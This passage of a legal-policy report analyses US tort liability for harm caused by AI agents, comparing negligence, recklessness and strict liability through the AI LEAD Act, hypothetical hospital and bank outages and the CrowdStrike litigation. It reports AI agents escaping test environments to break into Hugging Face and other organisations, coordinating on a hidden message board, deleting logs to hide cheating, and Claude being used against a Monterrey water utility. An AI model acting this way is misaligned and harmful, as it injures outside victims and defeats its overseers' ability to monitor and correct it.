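- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

The fourth ground, strict liability, applies whether or not the claimant bought anything from the developer. Under the first ground, negligence, the claimant must also prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Oddly, the bill does not impose this requirement on strict liability claims, so a claimant might try to avoid it by choosing that ground.

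Under the bill, a system's "design" includes any unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in it, so a developer could not escape liability simply by arguing that nobody had programmed an agent to hack. Training, testing and the choice of training data also count as design.

The bill treats operators, which it calls deployers, more leniently than developers. They become liable as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. They may also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital that carelessly left a misbehaving agent running would usually not be liable under the bill, although state law might still apply. Hawley's 2026 demand that reckless users should pay therefore added to his earlier proposal.

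The list of harms covers physical injury, property damage, financial and reputational injury, and severe emotional distress. Including financial injury would help a bank's customers, because ordinary product law often excludes financial losses like theirs. Developers could not use their contracts or terms of service to limit their liability unreasonably.

Only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals or their legal representatives, and classes of individuals can sue under the bill. Companies are not on the list, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and its findings mention harm to businesses. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a court would have trouble reading "individual" to include a company because the bill's definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately.

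The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it remained in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. If enacted, the bill would apply to any suit filed afterwards, even one over earlier harm. The date of the July 2026 intrusion would therefore not by itself exclude it.

### The model that OpenAI never sold

The Hugging Face incident does not fit ordinary product liability well. The internal model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype, according to OpenAI, and no customer received it. If a carmaker's prototype left a test track and hit a neighbour's house, the neighbour might have a good claim against the company for careless testing, but the company would not have sold anyone a defective car.

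OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, but that does not solve this. The harm to Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own use of a less protected version, not from a sale. A claimant could argue that the commercial version had the same dangerous tendencies, but would still have to connect a defect in that version to what happened in the test.

Negligence is the more natural claim because it does not require a sale. In *Garcia*, Conway applied Florida's rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take reasonable precautions. She found that releasing the app to the public created such a risk, but a company may create one without releasing anything if it tests hacking agents on a network with a path to the internet. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that the law allows compensation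 for the kind of losses it suffered.

The AI LEAD Act comes closer to covering the unsold model but falls short. Its definition of a developer includes a company that designs a system for its own commercial use, so OpenAI would qualify. But the strict-liability ground requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the model. The alternative-design test for negligent design refers to the same moment. A claimant would probably have to argue that the design was manifestly unreasonable, which removes the need to prove an alternative, or persuade a court that internal use counts as distribution.

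The remaining grounds for liability are not much stronger. OpenAI gave Hugging Face no warranty for the prototype, and the warning rules are written with a product's users in mind. OpenAI was also the deployer, but it did not modify another company's system, and no one has shown that it intentionally misused its own.

As written, Hawley's earlier product bill would probably leave Hugging Face, the best-known victim of the summer's incidents, without a claim of its own. Even if a court applied the bill's liability rules to a developer's own use of a system, Hugging Face could not sue because it is a company. The US attorney general could seek penalties, a state attorney general could ask for a court order, and individual users could sue if they could prove that the intrusion had harmed them. Congress could fix both gaps by extending the liability rules to a developer's own use of a system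 and letting companies sue.

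## What "reckless design" requires, compared with negligence and strict liability

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. Under the proposal in Hawley's op-ed, a developer would be liable only if it had designed its agents recklessly, which is harder to prove than carelessness and which ordinary product law does not require. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley supported a year earlier, would have required only negligence or, in some cases, a defect.

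### The tests for negligence and recklessness

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to be careful, did not take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognizes, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. Disputes about AI developers will often be about whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Under the Third Restatement, quoted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, people are negligent if they do not use reasonable care "under all the circumstances". Its three main factors are how likely harm was, how severe it could foreseeably be, and how burdensome precautions would have been.

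Judge Learned Hand had already expressed these factors as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. The expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

To be reckless under section 500 of the Second Restatement, a defendant must know of the danger, or know facts that would reveal it to a reasonable person, and the risk must be "substantially greater" than the risk that makes conduct negligent (Rapp, 2008, *The Wreckage of Recklessness*). The Third Restatement also takes into account whether the precaution was so small a burden, compared with the risk, that failing to take it showed indifference.

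A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Recklessness* (2022), is stricter, requiring the claimant to prove that the defendant's conduct made it "highly likely" that someone would suffer serious injury or die. The claimant must also prove that the defendant consciously chose a course of action, but not that the defendant intended the harm. Negligence, by contrast, can result from inadvertence or incompetence.

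Section 500 and the Massachusetts instruction both concern physical harm. They fit Hawley's example of a crashed emergency room but not his example of a bank that cannot pay out money, because closing a bank does not normally injure anyone physically. A statute can impose liability for recklessly causing other kinds of harm, and Hawley's would have had to do so to cover the bank.

It is hard to predict what a court will call reckless. Rapp found considerable confusion in the case law, including over how recklessness differs from negligence. In civil cases, a defendant who didn't know of a risk can still be reckless if the risk was so obvious that they should have known. Criminal law generally requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), quoted by the legal research service Alexi.

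The summer's incidents show the difference between an oversight and a choice. Anthropic blamed its models' intrusions into three organizations on a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). A mistake like that suggests negligence. OpenAI deliberately reduced its safeguards and kept one link from the test environment to outside software. A claimant could more easily call that reckless, although OpenAI had a legitimate reason to measure what its models could do.

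### An example with invented figures

As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an outage that would cost a hospital $20 million. The expected loss is 2% of $20 million, or $400,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would save $200,000 a year on average.

If the safeguard costs $150,000 a year, leaving it out is negligent under Hand's test because the safeguard costs less than it saves. But leaving it out is probably not reckless, because the cost is three-quarters of the saving, close enough that a developer could misjudge in good faith whether the safeguard was worth it.

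If the safeguard costs $2,000, it saves 100 times what it costs. A developer that knows the risk and still leaves the safeguard out may be reckless, because little besides indifference would explain the decision. A Massachusetts jury might still disagree, because a 2% chance is far below "highly likely".

Strict liability would make the developer pay for the outage in every case below, assuming the law allowed the hospital to recover this kind of loss.

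| What the developer did | Negligent? | Reckless? | Strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a $2,000 safeguard, knowing the risk | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Left out a $150,000 safeguard | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Left out a $250,000 safeguard | No | No | Yes |
| Installed the safeguard, but the outage happened anyway | No | No | Yes |

Even a negligent developer might not have to pay, because the hospital must also prove that the missing safeguard caused the outage. A safeguard that halves the risk would have prevented only about half of such outages, and the hospital must show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one. That would take evidence about the specific outage, such as logs showing that the agent had used a route the safeguard would have closed. The same problem would arise in proving recklessness. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have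 to show that the agent caused the outage.

Hand's test can also leave out people who benefit from the risky activity. Perry (2024) gives the example of a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 worth of risk. On the traditional test, the driver is negligent if he doesn't slow down. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, the delay also deprives patients of $480 worth of care, so slowing down does more harm than good. An AI developer could make the same argument about a safeguard that made a hospital's agent slower or less useful.

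In a real case, nobody would know the 2% figure with any confidence. A court could compare a developer's precautions with other developers' precautions, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that norms of reasonable AI safety practice were still emerging. He thought this made negligence harder to prove, though he expected negligence law to push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

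Claimants may not always need to know how a model works to prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. This inference is weaker for an agent that escapes through a previously unknown flaw, since even a careful developer might have missed it.

### Design defects and the cost of avoiding them

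Product liability is only slightly tougher on makers than negligence when the complaint is about design. To decide whether the claimant's alternative design is reasonable, a court weighs the harm it would prevent against its cost and any loss of usefulness, which is close to Hand's test. If the $150,000 safeguard were part of the agent's design, the evidence that it was worth having would support both a negligence claim and a design claim. Leaving out the $250,000 safeguard would probably not make the design defective.

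"Strict" describes the rule for manufacturing defects better than the rule for design defects. A carmaker is liable for a cracked brake line no matter how carefully it inspected the car. In a design claim, the court judges the product rather than the company's state of mind, so the claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable but doesn't have to show which employees saw a warning or what they made of it.

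A claimant who had to prove recklessness would need that sort of evidence. The law sometimes requires proof of recklessness, but usually for a special reason. Rapp explains that people who play sports accept the risk of being hurt by another player's carelessness, so they can sue only for something worse. Proving recklessness can also overcome some governments' immunity from lawsuits or justify punitive damages. A hospital that has never dealt with an AI company has not accepted any risk from the company's agents, and the company does not have a government's immunity.

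The harder test, recklessness, would leave the hospital worse off only if it replaced existing law. If the hospital could still sue for negligence in state court, a federal recklessness claim would be an extra option. The accounts of Hawley's op-ed do not make clear whether he intended to replace existing law or add to it.

Hawley may have chosen recklessness to make his proposal easier for other Republicans to accept. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) complained that the AI LEAD Act would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools". A developer that took ordinary precautions would have much less to fear from a recklessness test. Recklessness may also have seemed a natural choice for a plan that included criminal penalties.

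### What developers knew after the first incidents

If liability depends on what a company knew, each incident makes the next one harder to excuse. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known they might. "Once we've had a second or third or fourth, we can't say that anymore," Kajunju said (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

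By the autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced, within a few weeks of one another, serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advisory written soon after the Hugging Face incident, recommended that companies using agents treat autonomous hacking as inevitable. A developer or a large operator could now hardly claim that nobody had thought an agent might break into a computer.

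But a developer can know that agents are able to hack without knowing that a particular test is dangerous. It might know about the Hugging Face incident, build what it believes is a secure sandbox, and still lose control of its agents through a flaw that no one had found before. Kajunju's argument shows that the general risk was known, but a claimant would still have to prove that the developer ignored an easy way to reduce it.

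OpenAI has made that part easier to prove in any future case. TechSpot reported that after the breach, the company promised stronger isolation, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring. If it later ran a similar test without these safeguards, it would have difficulty claiming it had not thought of them.

The other side mainly argues, as Johnson put it, that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading AI company directed, asked or even suggested that agents hack anyone. This is a strong defence to a charge that requires intent, as most hacking charges do. Participants in the October panel that Keith covered also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent had done something unlawful.

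It is a much weaker defence to a claim of recklessness. Under the Massachusetts instruction, the defendant must have intended the risky conduct but need not have intended the result. OpenAI's staff chose to run the tests, to reduce the safeguards and to resume after the outage in July. A court would examine those decisions, whatever the agents then did by themselves.

Ohm made the opposing case at the hearing. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. The substitution shows how serious the acts were, but it assumes away the difficulty of holding a company responsible for what an agent does. An employee who breaks into a server has a guilty mind, and the law has settled rules on when the employer must answer for it, but it has no such rules for an agent.

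Whether OpenAI itself was reckless is harder to decide than either side suggests. In its favour, it closed the weak points it knew about after the July outage, and the agents then got out through a different flaw. But it had had warnings since May and was not running its system for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. Because OpenAI already had that system, using it may have been a small burden compared with the risk, though the company has not published the cost.

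OpenAI's defence that its leaders did not understand the agents' message board would be good if a court asked only what those leaders actually realized. It might fail if the court asked what a reasonable company would have realized from the facts. The warnings had also reached different teams. A claimant would try to combine the warnings, while OpenAI would say that no one person had seen them all.

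According to Justia's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained*, a California court held in *Fenimore v. Regents of University of California* (2016) that a jury could treat a hospital's pattern of knowingly understaffing to save money, in breach of regulations, as worse than simple negligence. A developer that repeatedly went without monitoring to save time would be in a similar position. But the hospital was subject to staffing regulations, and the developer may have no equivalent rule to follow.

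Some of the evidence about what OpenAI knew is still missing. In May, an attack using hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a software package registry, to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If the researchers are right, agents were attacking outsiders two months before the Hugging Face incident. That would count towards recklessness only if OpenAI knew about it, or about facts that made it obvious, before running the July tests.

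In a 9 September letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026) similarly asked when the company had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and when its board's safety committee had been told about the breaches. The answers could matter more to a recklessness claim than the agents' actions.

Jurors may not apply these distinctions strictly. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may take an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. That would help claimants, but it could also lead jurors to treat a risk as obvious only because they know the outcome.

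### Ohm's proposal for strict liability

Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death, LaCasse reported. That rule would make most of this argument about knowledge unnecessary. If an agent crashed an emergency room's computer systems and a patient died, the family would not have to prove that the developer had been careless, let alone reckless. It would still have to prove that the crash caused the death, which could be difficult if the patient was already very ill.

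The best-known argument for strict liability compares AI development with activities the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must compensate anyone injured as a result, even if they took reasonable precautions. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing the most advanced AI should be treated in much the same way.

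The comparison is stronger if care cannot remove the danger. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne (2026) notes that AI company leaders have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorized actions that harm others. Hawthorne asks whether negligence is then an adequate framework. In the invented example, a developer that installs the safeguard still leaves the hospital with a 1% chance of a $20 million outage. Under negligence law the hospital bears that risk, although the developer created it.

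Congress has already made companies strictly liable for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. LawAI cites this precedent in arguing that developers should by default bear the cost of the gravest harms, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Ohm's rule would cover such an attack only if someone was badly hurt.

Calo doubts that courts will go this far under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Congress could overrule them, but the same objection would apply. A developer that paid for every serious injury would not collect all the benefits its agents brought to other people, so it might withhold an agent that would prevent more deaths than it caused.

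The comparison with dynamite also doesn't fit every agent. Weil's description of abnormally dangerous activities includes the condition that they be uncommon, as blasting is. Agents that book appointments are becoming ordinary office software. Testing an agent's hacking skills with some of its safeguards switched off is much closer to blasting, and a rule limited to such tests would be easier to defend than one covering all agents.

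Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, objects to relying on existing injury law while norms for AI are so new. He also fears that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, according to Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*. His objection about norms applies more to negligence than to strict liability, because strict liability does not require a court to know what careful developers do. His concern about smaller developers is more serious, since damages for one death could exceed what a small company can pay.

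Ohm also includes deployers, which is harder to justify. A hospital that chose an agent carefully and supervised it well could still owe damages for a death it had no practical way to prevent. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with other companies bearing a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Strict liability for the developer and negligence for the operator would come closer to Lior's view.

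None of the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic have described is known to have injured anyone, so Ohm's strict liability would not have applied to them. Hugging Face would still have had to prove negligence.

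## Hospital and bank outages: who could recover for the harm

Liu reported that Hawley summed up his principle at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". American injury law is narrower, because even a reckless developer pays only for losses that its conduct caused and that the law compensates. A patient hurt when an emergency room's computers crash has an injury that the law compensates but may struggle to prove what caused it. Bank customers who cannot access their money can easily show the cause, but courts usually refuse to compensate that kind of loss.

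As far as the public record shows, no AI agent had caused a hospital or bank outage by early December 2026. That record is incomplete, partly because the law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their most advanced models, as Ohm told the senators, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The best evidence of what such an outage would do comes from computer failures that did not involve agents.

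### What earlier outages did to hospitals

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, software that businesses use to protect their computers from attack. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). Technicians had to repair each computer by hand. The outage was close to both of Hawley's examples.

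In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on American hospitals. Every few hours, they probed the internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic, a patient records system. They compared 19 July with the two weeks before it and the two weeks after. Of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption immediately after the update.

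The timing makes CrowdStrike the likely cause in most cases. Failures in the connections that hospitals use to share patient records averaged 6 a day before the outage, rose to 128 on the day, and fell to about 10 a day afterwards. The researchers also found 1,098 services that had gone down and sorted them by purpose. About 22% (239) dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. More than half were unrelated to care or could not be identified. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but nearly 8% were out for more than 48.

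Tully and colleagues counted systems that stopped responding, not patients who were harmed. A hospital might have kept using paper records to treat patients, which nobody could detect by probing its network.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* comes closer to measuring harm. The 2017 attack used ransomware, malicious software that locks computers so that attackers can demand payment. Infected hospitals in Britain's National Health Service had significantly fewer attendances and admissions, and five had to divert emergency patients. The study reported no increase in deaths but described mortality as a crude measure of harm. For example, a patient whose stroke treatment is delayed may survive with permanent brain damage.

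An agent's attack could also disrupt hospitals for much longer than the CrowdStrike outage did. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident, cites figures that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its usual systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days and costs $10 million on average. A longer disruption would delay care for more patients, but each would still have to prove that the delay caused an injury.

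### A delayed patient's claim

Suppose an agent crashes a hospital's computers, and a stroke patient waits three hours for a scan and is left permanently disabled. To recover damages from the developer, the patient must show that the agent caused the crash, that the crash caused the delay, and that the delay caused the disability. Computer logs and hospital records might be enough to prove the first two. Whether the delay caused the disability is a medical question and usually harder to settle, because some stroke patients are left disabled even with prompt treatment.

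It can be hard to prove that a delay in treatment harmed a particular patient. In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, 40 would recover fully if doctors treated them promptly, but only 25 would after a three-hour delay. The delay therefore prevents 15 recoveries. Of the 75 delayed patients who do not recover, 60 would not have recovered with prompt treatment either. For any one of the 75, the chance that the delay made the difference is 15 in 75, or 20%.

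A civil claimant generally has to show a more than 50% chance that the defendant caused the harm. The outage disabled 15 of the 75 patients, so the chance for any one of them is 20%. Unless doctors could identify the 15 by other evidence, all 75 might lose. Proving that the developer was reckless would not help, because it would not show which patients the outage disabled.

Some states let patients recover damages for the lost chance itself. Here, the delay cut the patient's chance of recovery by 15 percentage points. If damages for the disability would normally be $2 million, the patient might receive 15% of that, or $300,000. But courts developed this rule mainly for malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals, and an AI developer would argue that it applies only to those claims.

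The developer would also blame the hospital. According to Tully and colleagues, hospitals need a way to keep working when their computers fail but are often poorly prepared for it, and working without computers makes medical errors more likely. If the staff had practised ordering scans on paper, the patient might have been scanned in time.

In most states, a jury would divide the fault between the developer and the hospital. Suppose the damages are $1 million, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the hospital. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient collects $600,000 from the developer and must get the rest from the hospital. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from either defendant, which can then seek contribution from the other.

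In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators on behalf of LawAI, Arnold (2023) recommended joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems, because victims will have limited information about which of the companies that built and ran a system was responsible. The rule would protect a patient whose hospital had run out of money, but it would do so by making the developer pay for the hospital's mistakes, which seems harsh if the developer was only slightly at fault.

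If the hospital itself sued the developer, for example over the cost of repairing its systems, the hospital's share of the fault would normally reduce its award.

### When an operator or a criminal is also involved

A developer might also argue that it isn't liable because someone else's act came between its conduct and the injury. Lawyers call such an act an intervening cause. It can end the defendant's liability, particularly if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

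When an agent escapes from the developer's own test, as in the Hugging Face incident, there may be no outsider to blame. The developer could still argue the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. Arnold warned in 2023 that courts might accept this argument when a model shows unexpected capabilities, although he called "the model did it" an untenable defence. The summer's disclosures have made unforeseeability much harder to argue.

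An operator's ordinary carelessness would not usually break the chain of causation either. A developer can expect some hospitals to give an agent more access than it needs, so both the developer and the hospital might be liable for the resulting harm. The developer would have a better argument against liability if it had repeatedly told the hospital to switch the agent off and the hospital had refused.

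Claimants have a harder case when a deliberate crime caused the harm. According to Arnold, existing law may treat the criminal's act as an intervening cause that cuts off the developer's liability. Participants at the October panel that Keith covered said liability may be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open-source model.

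But under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime was one of the reasons its conduct was negligent. For example, a hotel that fails to repair a broken lock cannot escape liability just because a burglar came through the door. A patient could make the same argument against a developer that left out a safeguard meant to stop criminals from using its model to attack hospitals.

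Responsibility can be mixed in cases like the attack on the water utility in Monterrey, which Gaudette described to the subcommittee, because people directed the attack but used AI to help carry it out. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an unidentified adversary who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in break-ins at several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. After getting into the utility's office network in January, the adversary had Claude gather information about the rest of it.

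Dragos found no sign that the adversary behind the crime had set out to attack the equipment that runs the water system. Claude identified a server that linked the office network to that equipment as an important target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. It made more than 2,800 attempts, according to 葉's account of Gaudette's testimony, and all of them failed.

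If the attack had cut off a hospital's water and injured a patient, the adversary would have been liable, but nobody knows who that is. Arnold pointed out that victims get nothing when they can sue only small, hostile actors with limited funds. A claim against Anthropic would probably have depended on whether Claude had adequate safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI would have been in a stronger position than Anthropic. It told Infosecurity Magazine that other companies' models had carried out the attack, while GPT-4.1 analysed and summarized the stolen material, a task that also has legitimate uses in security work (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). Dragos also found that Claude did most of the technical work. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

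A court might have found the utility partly at fault if it had still been using default passwords. That could matter in the United States because, according to Gaudette, many small and midsize utilities there lack the staff and funding to monitor their networks.

Before the summer's disclosures, Dragos wrote that it was not seeing attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Attacks that physically damage industrial plants have stayed rare because they require engineering knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). One intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer by forcing open valves that flooded them with liquid carbon dioxide. Claude supplied some of the missing industrial knowledge in Monterrey. An attacker would need less of this knowledge to close a bank or an emergency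 room, since crashing ordinary Windows computers might be enough.

### The bank's customers

Suppose an agent shuts down a bank for two days. One customer misses a rent payment and owes a $75 late fee, and a shopkeeper loses a sale because he cannot pay a supplier. Both can show that the outage caused their losses, but these are pure economic losses, meaning financial losses that do not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. American courts generally do not award damages for such losses in negligence cases, and product liability has a similar limit.

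The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). Workers at a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship could not use it for two weeks. The Court held that the company could not recover from the dry dock, because the ship belonged to someone else. The bank's customers are in much the same position. The agent disrupted the bank's computers, and the customers lost money only because they depended on the bank.

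The rule also applies to much larger accidents. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away.

Courts mainly worry about where liability would end. If an outage costs each of a bank's 2 million customers $50, the total is $100 million. Landlords and suppliers who did not get paid on time could then claim too, and so could the people they failed to pay. An accident usually injures fewer people physically, and their number is easier to establish. The rule gives developers some protection against ruinous claims but leaves innocent customers to bear their own losses.

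Customers have some ways around this rule. Someone who could not buy medicine and became seriously ill would have a physical injury, although proving the cause might again be difficult. A customer might also have a claim under the bank's account agreement, but that agreement may limit what the bank owes. Congress could also change the rule by statute. The AI LEAD Act would cover financial injury. LaCasse reported that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack.

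The bank would have a better claim than its customers. If the agent damaged the bank's machines, the bank could seek the income it lost as a result. If the agent only deleted data or locked out the staff, a court would have to decide whether that counted as property damage, and courts have disagreed about whether data are property for this purpose. Hugging Face would face the same question if it sued OpenAI for negligence.

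Ohm's proposal for strict liability might also help the bank. Liu describes it as covering damage to critical infrastructure as well as injuries and deaths, a broader scope than LaCasse described. A bank might qualify as critical infrastructure, but its customers would still need Congress to specify that the liability covers their financial losses.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' suit over the 2024 CrowdStrike outage tests what a software maker pays when its mistake stops other people's systems. Delta estimates that it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights. It also had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*.

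Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Its claims include breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and strict liability for a defective product, which is the claim closest to Hawley's argument. In May 2025 the judge dismissed part of the suit but let most of it proceed.

That decision did not establish that CrowdStrike owed Delta anything. The two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report CrowdStrike filed that month. In its next quarterly report, for the period to 30 April, CrowdStrike also said that it faced lawsuits over the outage.

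Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their offers of help. If that is true, CrowdStrike could argue that Delta made its own losses worse. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a hospital that was slow to restore its systems.

Passengers have done worse than Delta so far. They sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance over delayed and cancelled flights, but Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed the case in June 2025. CrowdStrike said that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when passengers sue a software company rather than an airline. Their appeal was still pending in March 2026.

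The reasoning in the CrowdStrike ruling depends on a statute about airlines, so it would not stop a hospital patient or a bank customer from suing an AI developer. The ruling also does not show how courts would apply the rule on pure economic loss. Computer Weekly wrote that the ruling shielded CrowdStrike from consumer suits over disruption to its customers, which is too broad.

Pitman also dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026. They had alleged that the company misled them about its software testing and had no quality assurance team. Pitman found that they had not adequately alleged an intent to defraud. His ruling concerned the company's statements to investors, so it does little to establish what CrowdStrike owes people the outage harmed.

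In its accounts, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters, after insurance, over the two financial years to January 2026. That is about 3% of the $5.4 billion that ITPro gives as the estimated cost to affected companies, and it includes legal and professional fees as well as any compensation. CrowdStrike described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and said insurance would fully cover them.

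CrowdStrike also offered customers discounts, extra software and longer subscriptions, according to its quarterly report. A company has a commercial reason to do this for customers it wants to keep, but not to compensate a hospital that never bought anything from it. A win for Delta could change the figures considerably, because Delta says it lost $500 million, almost three times what CrowdStrike had recorded for the whole outage.

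## Whether liability would make developers more careful

Whether liability would make developers more attentive, as Hawley predicts, depends on how much of the damage they expect to pay for. A developer that expected to pay for 3% of it, roughly CrowdStrike's share of the estimated loss from its 2024 outage, would have little reason to change.

### The economic argument

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without a regulator telling it which ones. It also has a reason to give up an activity whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, as Shavell (2005), an economist at Harvard Law School, explains. An AI developer might therefore make a hacking test safer or decide not to run it.

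In the earlier invented example, an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an outage that costs a hospital $20 million. A safeguard costing $150,000 a year would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer $200,000 a year in expected damages, so the developer would install it. But if the hospital had only an even chance of tracing the outage to the developer and winning, the saving would fall to $100,000, and the developer would not install the safeguard even though it would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm a year.

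Negligence can give the developer a stronger reason to install the safeguard, because a careful developer pays nothing even if an outage happens. Installing it would remove all $400,000 of expected damages instead of half. This assumes the hospital could always prove that the missing safeguard caused the outage, which would often be difficult.

The table shows how much the developer would save each year in expected damages by installing the $150,000 safeguard. Under a recklessness test, the developer would probably save nothing, because leaving out a safeguard this expensive is probably not reckless.

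| What the developer expects | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay in full for every outage it is liable for | $200,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| To escape half of the claims | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| To have only $10 million to pay with | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

Hawley's proposed standard therefore gives the weakest incentive of the three. It would push developers to install the $2,000 safeguard, but they would need another reason to install the $150,000 one. State negligence law might supply that reason if Hawley's legislation left it in place. Developers might also take more care than a recklessness test requires, since they can't easily predict what a jury will call reckless.

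### Where the argument breaks down

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control accidents. He argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

The largest AI developers could probably pay for one hospital's outage. An outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's could bankrupt a smaller company. Once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, it has no more to lose from a larger accident. Shavell found that people in this position take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. His model is about individuals, but he expected many of its conclusions to apply to firms. A firm can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

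Damages offer no protection against human extinction, the worst outcome that AI executives have warned about, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Murphy wants the bill to threaten company heads with prison, which would avoid part of the problem with damages because they could still be imprisoned if their company went bankrupt.

Developers may also escape suit because their victims never identify them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem. The problem is serious for AI agents. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI disclosed it. An agent that deletes logs to hide its cheating may also destroy the evidence a victim would need.

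The rule on pure economic loss also weakens the incentive, because a developer that does not have to pay for bank customers' losses has no financial reason to prevent them.

Shavell's point about knowledge supports liability, because a developer normally knows more about its agents than a government agency does, and under liability it can use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. Hawley's test reduces this advantage, because a court would have to judge the developer's precautions and knowledge from evidence that the developer mostly holds.

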